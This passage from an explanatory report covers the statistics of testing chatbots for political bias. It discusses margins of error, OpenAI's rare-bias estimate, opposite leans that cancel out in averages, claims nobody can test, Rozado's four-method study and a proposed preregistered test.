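or about 1.2 percentage points either way. The graders are a larger source of uncertainty, since two models disagreed about 8% of pairs and two people about 15%, and adding more pairs wouldn't make them agree.

The pairs also aren't fully independent, because each topic has nine of them. A model that mishandles one pair about abortion is probably more likely to mishandle the others. If ρ is the correlation between results on the same topic, the margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + 8ρ). It would be 1.9 points if ρ were 0.2, and 3.5 points if ρ were 1, which would mean the nine pairs on a topic always pass or fail together. Anthropic warns that results may vary between runs by more than its confidence intervals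 suggest.

Claims that bias is very rare need far more data. If a share p of answers is biased, the chance of seeing none in n random answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who finds no biased answers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 unbiased answers, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. To lower that limit to 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 unbiased answers.

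Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for those effects. If a grader catches only 60% of biased answers, the limit rises to 5/n, and the tester needs 50,000 answers.

OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any signs of political bias, based on a representative sample of real traffic. It doesn't give the sample size, although it could easily have graded 30,000 answers, or the score at which an answer counts as showing signs of bias.

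The estimate's main weakness is that its denominator includes answers with little chance of being politically biased, such as pasta recipes. Assuming that 1% of answers were political and that these included all the biased ones, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean a rate of 1% among political answers.

Public collections of chatbot conversations give a rough idea of how many are political. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) found political content in 3.3% of conversations in WildChat and 3.9% in LMSYS-Chat, which comes from a site for comparing models. At 3.3%, OpenAI's limit would be about 0.3% of political answers. However, Zu counts anything that touches on government, even requests for help with official forms, and only about 9% of the political messages argued or expressed an opinion. If bias could arise in only a tenth of political conversations, the limit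 would rise to about 3% of the answers in those conversations. These figures are rough because Zu counted conversations while OpenAI counted answers, and neither collection is a representative sample of ChatGPT's users.

A rate of 3% might still be acceptable. But someone who takes "under 0.01%" to mean one biased answer in 10,000 political questions could be wrong by a factor of several hundred. The total number of biased answers also matters. Zu cites OpenAI's report that people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. If each got one answer, 0.01% would be 1.8 million answers a week.

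### Leans that cancel out

An average can hide bias as well as dilute it. In the last days before the November 2026 midterms, researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five US states ask the same election questions in their own accounts, with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and then off. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that switching memory on moved the answers towards the user's own party. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) without knowing whether memory was on. The shift was small, about a tenth of a point, and the results are preliminary.

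If half the users are Democrats whose answers shift by −0.1 and half are Republicans whose answers shift by +0.1, the average shift is zero. A tester who reported only that average would wrongly conclude that memory has no political effect. To detect the effect, the tester can multiply each Democrat's shift by −1 and each Republican's by +1 before averaging, which gives 0.1.

Opposite leans can also cancel out when results are averaged across models. In an October 2026 study, two models were asked whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The average of their answers would be split almost evenly between the parties.

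Models' left and right leans on different issues cancel out less often than people sometimes suggest. Aldahoul and colleagues describe their 43 models as moderate overall because strongly partisan positions offset each other. This is true of some models, such as Mistral Large, which was liberal on abortion and immigration but strongly conservative on policing. On the survey questions, however, about half of the models' positions on individual issues were further left than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were further right than the average strong Republican's, which left little to offset the positions on the left.

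Reporting results separately by issue and by type of user keeps opposite leans from cancelling out, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If a tester checks 20 groups for a lean at the usual 5% significance level, and the model has no lean in any of them, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. So the tester should choose the groups beforehand.

### Claims that nobody can test

Suppose a critic says that a chatbot leans left, but a questionnaire shows no lean. The critic replies that questionnaires are artificial and asks for essays. The chatbot's essays for the left and the right are equally good, so the critic tries jokes about politicians, then answers in Spanish, and eventually finds a difference. Each request was reasonable, since a model can pass one test and fail another. But no result could have counted against the critic's claim, and the difference may be due to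 chance. If a model has no lean, five independent tests at the 5% significance level have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result.

Defenders of a model can likewise find a reason to reject any test that shows bias. They can reject a questionnaire because users don't ask multiple-choice questions, a test of short answers because users don't set word limits, and a panel of readers because partisans see bias everywhere. Each of these objections has some merit. But if a defender raises a new one after every unfavourable result, no test could disprove their claim that the model is unbiased.

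Both sides can also keep the same test but change how they analyse the results. For example, Anthropic gives all its pairs equal weight and suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by how much they matter to the public. That is sensible, but a critic who picks the weights after seeing the results could adjust the weight on immigration to get the desired score. The analyst who repeated the Washington Post's test made a similar choice by dropping questions after the results were out.

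An objection is useful if it leads to a testable prediction. OpenAI objected that the study in which GPT chose Democrats used a developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. If so, people using the app should get different answers. In the study of 160 app users, judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. This supports OpenAI's objection, although those users hadn't forbidden the chatbot to hedge. A cleaner test would use the first study's wording in the app.

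A critic or a company can show good faith by saying, before the next test, what result would change their mind. If neither can do so, their disagreement probably isn't about evidence.

### Whether agreement between tests proves a lean

Critics can reasonably answer objections to a particular test by saying that many different methods, though all flawed, have found a left lean, and it would be odd if they were all wrong in the same direction. Hagendorff made this argument from the number of studies that agree. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, makes a more careful case by applying four methods to the same 20 chatbots.

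| What Rozado measured | How | What counted as neutral | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of partisan phrases | Counting 2,000 two-word phrases typical of one party in Congress | Equal similarity to both parties' speeches | Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English |
| Policy recommendations on 27 topics | GPT-4o-mini labelled them left, centrist or right | GPT-4o-mini's idea of the centre | The grader may share the lean |
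| Texts about 290 public figures | GPT-4o-mini labelled them positive, neutral or negative | Equal warmth towards both sides | The figures may have done different things |
| Answers to three political quizzes | GPT-3.5 matched answers to the quizzes' options | The midpoint of each quiz | The quizzes' authors chose the midpoint |

The chatbots leaned left on average by all four methods. The methods use different reference points, so the finding doesn't depend on any single idea of neutrality. Rozado also checked the phrase counts on a million news articles from 48 outlets, and the counts had a correlation of 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' politics by the company AllSides.

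When four methods agree that a model leans left, the strength of that evidence depends on whether the methods could share a flaw. Suppose each has a 30% chance of wrongly finding a left lean in a neutral model. If their errors are independent, all four will be wrong less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008). If there is also a 20% chance of a shared flaw that makes all four point left, that figure rises to about 21%. Assuming all four would always detect a real lean, their agreement is about 123 times as likely for a left-leaning model as for a neutral one in the first case, but only about five times as likely in the second.

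Rozado's four methods overlap. The phrase counts use the same texts that GPT-4o-mini labelled for the recommendations and the public figures. An unusual batch of answers could affect all three results, and bias in GPT-4o-mini's labelling could affect two. All four methods also use American definitions of left and right.

However, Rozado's study includes a check on whether the four methods label everything left-wing. Rozado also tested two models deliberately trained to be partisan, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, and all four methods placed RightwingGPT on the right. The methods could still shift every model somewhat to the left of its true position. The phrase counts put LeftwingGPT far to the left and RightwingGPT only slightly to the right, which is a sign of such a shift. Rozado suggests that Republican phrases may be rarer in ordinary language.

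The methods' results differ more on details. Base models scored near the centre on the quizzes but leaned mildly left on the other three methods. Rozado thinks their incoherent answers to the quizzes may explain this. The combined index ranked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash as the most biased of the 20 models, but later in 2025 American readers saw the least slant in Google's models. The readers judged different versions, and Rozado warns that another mixture of methods might produce another ranking. The index also can't show where neutral is, because it averages z-scores, which measure how far each model is from the study's average.

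Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 Swedish political issues and compared about 148,000 of the resulting texts with the parties' positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models favoured no party and usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, except for Grok, which deviated on migration, crime and gender. These results count against the general claim that chatbots are left-wing, as does Barmettler's study of Swiss referenda, in which models that had leaned left on a questionnaire agreed most with a centrist party. The Swedish results don't contradict Rozado, however, since a position in the middle of Swedish politics may be on the left in America.

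The result can depend on the comparison group, even within one country. Aldahoul and colleagues had models answer as voters, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices. Every model was on the Democratic side of the scale built from voters' answers, but the models were spread across most of the gap between the parties on the main partisan dimension of votes in Congress.

The agreement among the four methods is therefore good evidence that most chatbots of the time leaned left by American standards when they wrote about American politics. The methods have mostly different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to have all got the direction wrong. They are much weaker evidence of how large the lean was or which model leaned most, because they often give different answers to those questions.

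### An example of a testable claim

Evidence could prove either a critic or a company wrong about this claim: "When Americans ask this chatbot to argue for one side of a political dispute, it gives one side better help more often than the other, by more than 3 percentage points." To make it testable, they would have to write down the following before the test.

- **Model:** one named version, in the public app, in English, with default settings, a new account and memory switched off.
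- **Prompts:** 3,000 pairs of opposing requests on 600 issues, drawn at random from bills and ballot measures. One Democrat and one Republican must agree that the two requests in each pair are equally fair and that neither requires a false statement. The prompts stay private until the test is over.
- **Reference point:** equal help for both sides, so a lean of zero.
- **Graders:** three Democrats and three Republicans for each pair. They don't know which chatbot wrote the answers, and they say which answer gives better help or that the two are about equal. The majority view in each party counts as that party's verdict.
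- **Threshold:** a lean of 3 points, with a 90% confidence interval that allows for several pairs sharing an issue.

The critic and the company could agree on a different threshold, as long as they do so before the test. If readers judge 20% of pairs unequal and results on the same issue are slightly correlated (ρ = 0.1), the interval will extend about 1.6 points on either side of the measured lean. The test needs 18,000 judgements, or 1,000 people reading 18 pairs each.

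The readers should also judge some answers from a model instructed to help one side less. If they don't notice the difference, finding that the chatbot helps both sides equally would mean little. To catch opposite leans that cancel out overall, the testers can divide the issues into eight policy areas beforehand and report each one separately. Each area has only about 375 pairs, so the margin for each would be wider, at 10 points.

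| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Both parties' intervals lie beyond 3 points, on the same side | The claim is right, and the chatbot gives that side better help |
| Both intervals lie within 3 points of zero | The claim is wrong, and any lean is smaller than the threshold |
| Each party sees a lean of more than 3 points against itself | The readers' loyalties are affecting the verdicts, so the test can't settle the claim |
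| Anything else | Undecided, and the testers need more pairs |

For example, the Republican readers might prefer the left's answer in 14% of pairs and the right's in 8%, a lean of 6 points (interval 4.3 to 7.7). The Democratic readers might prefer the left's answer in 12% and the right's in 7%, a lean of 5 points (interval 3.5 to 6.5). The critic would then be right. The company could still argue that a lean of 5 or 6 points is harmless, but it could no longer say that the chatbot helps both sides equally with requests of this kind.
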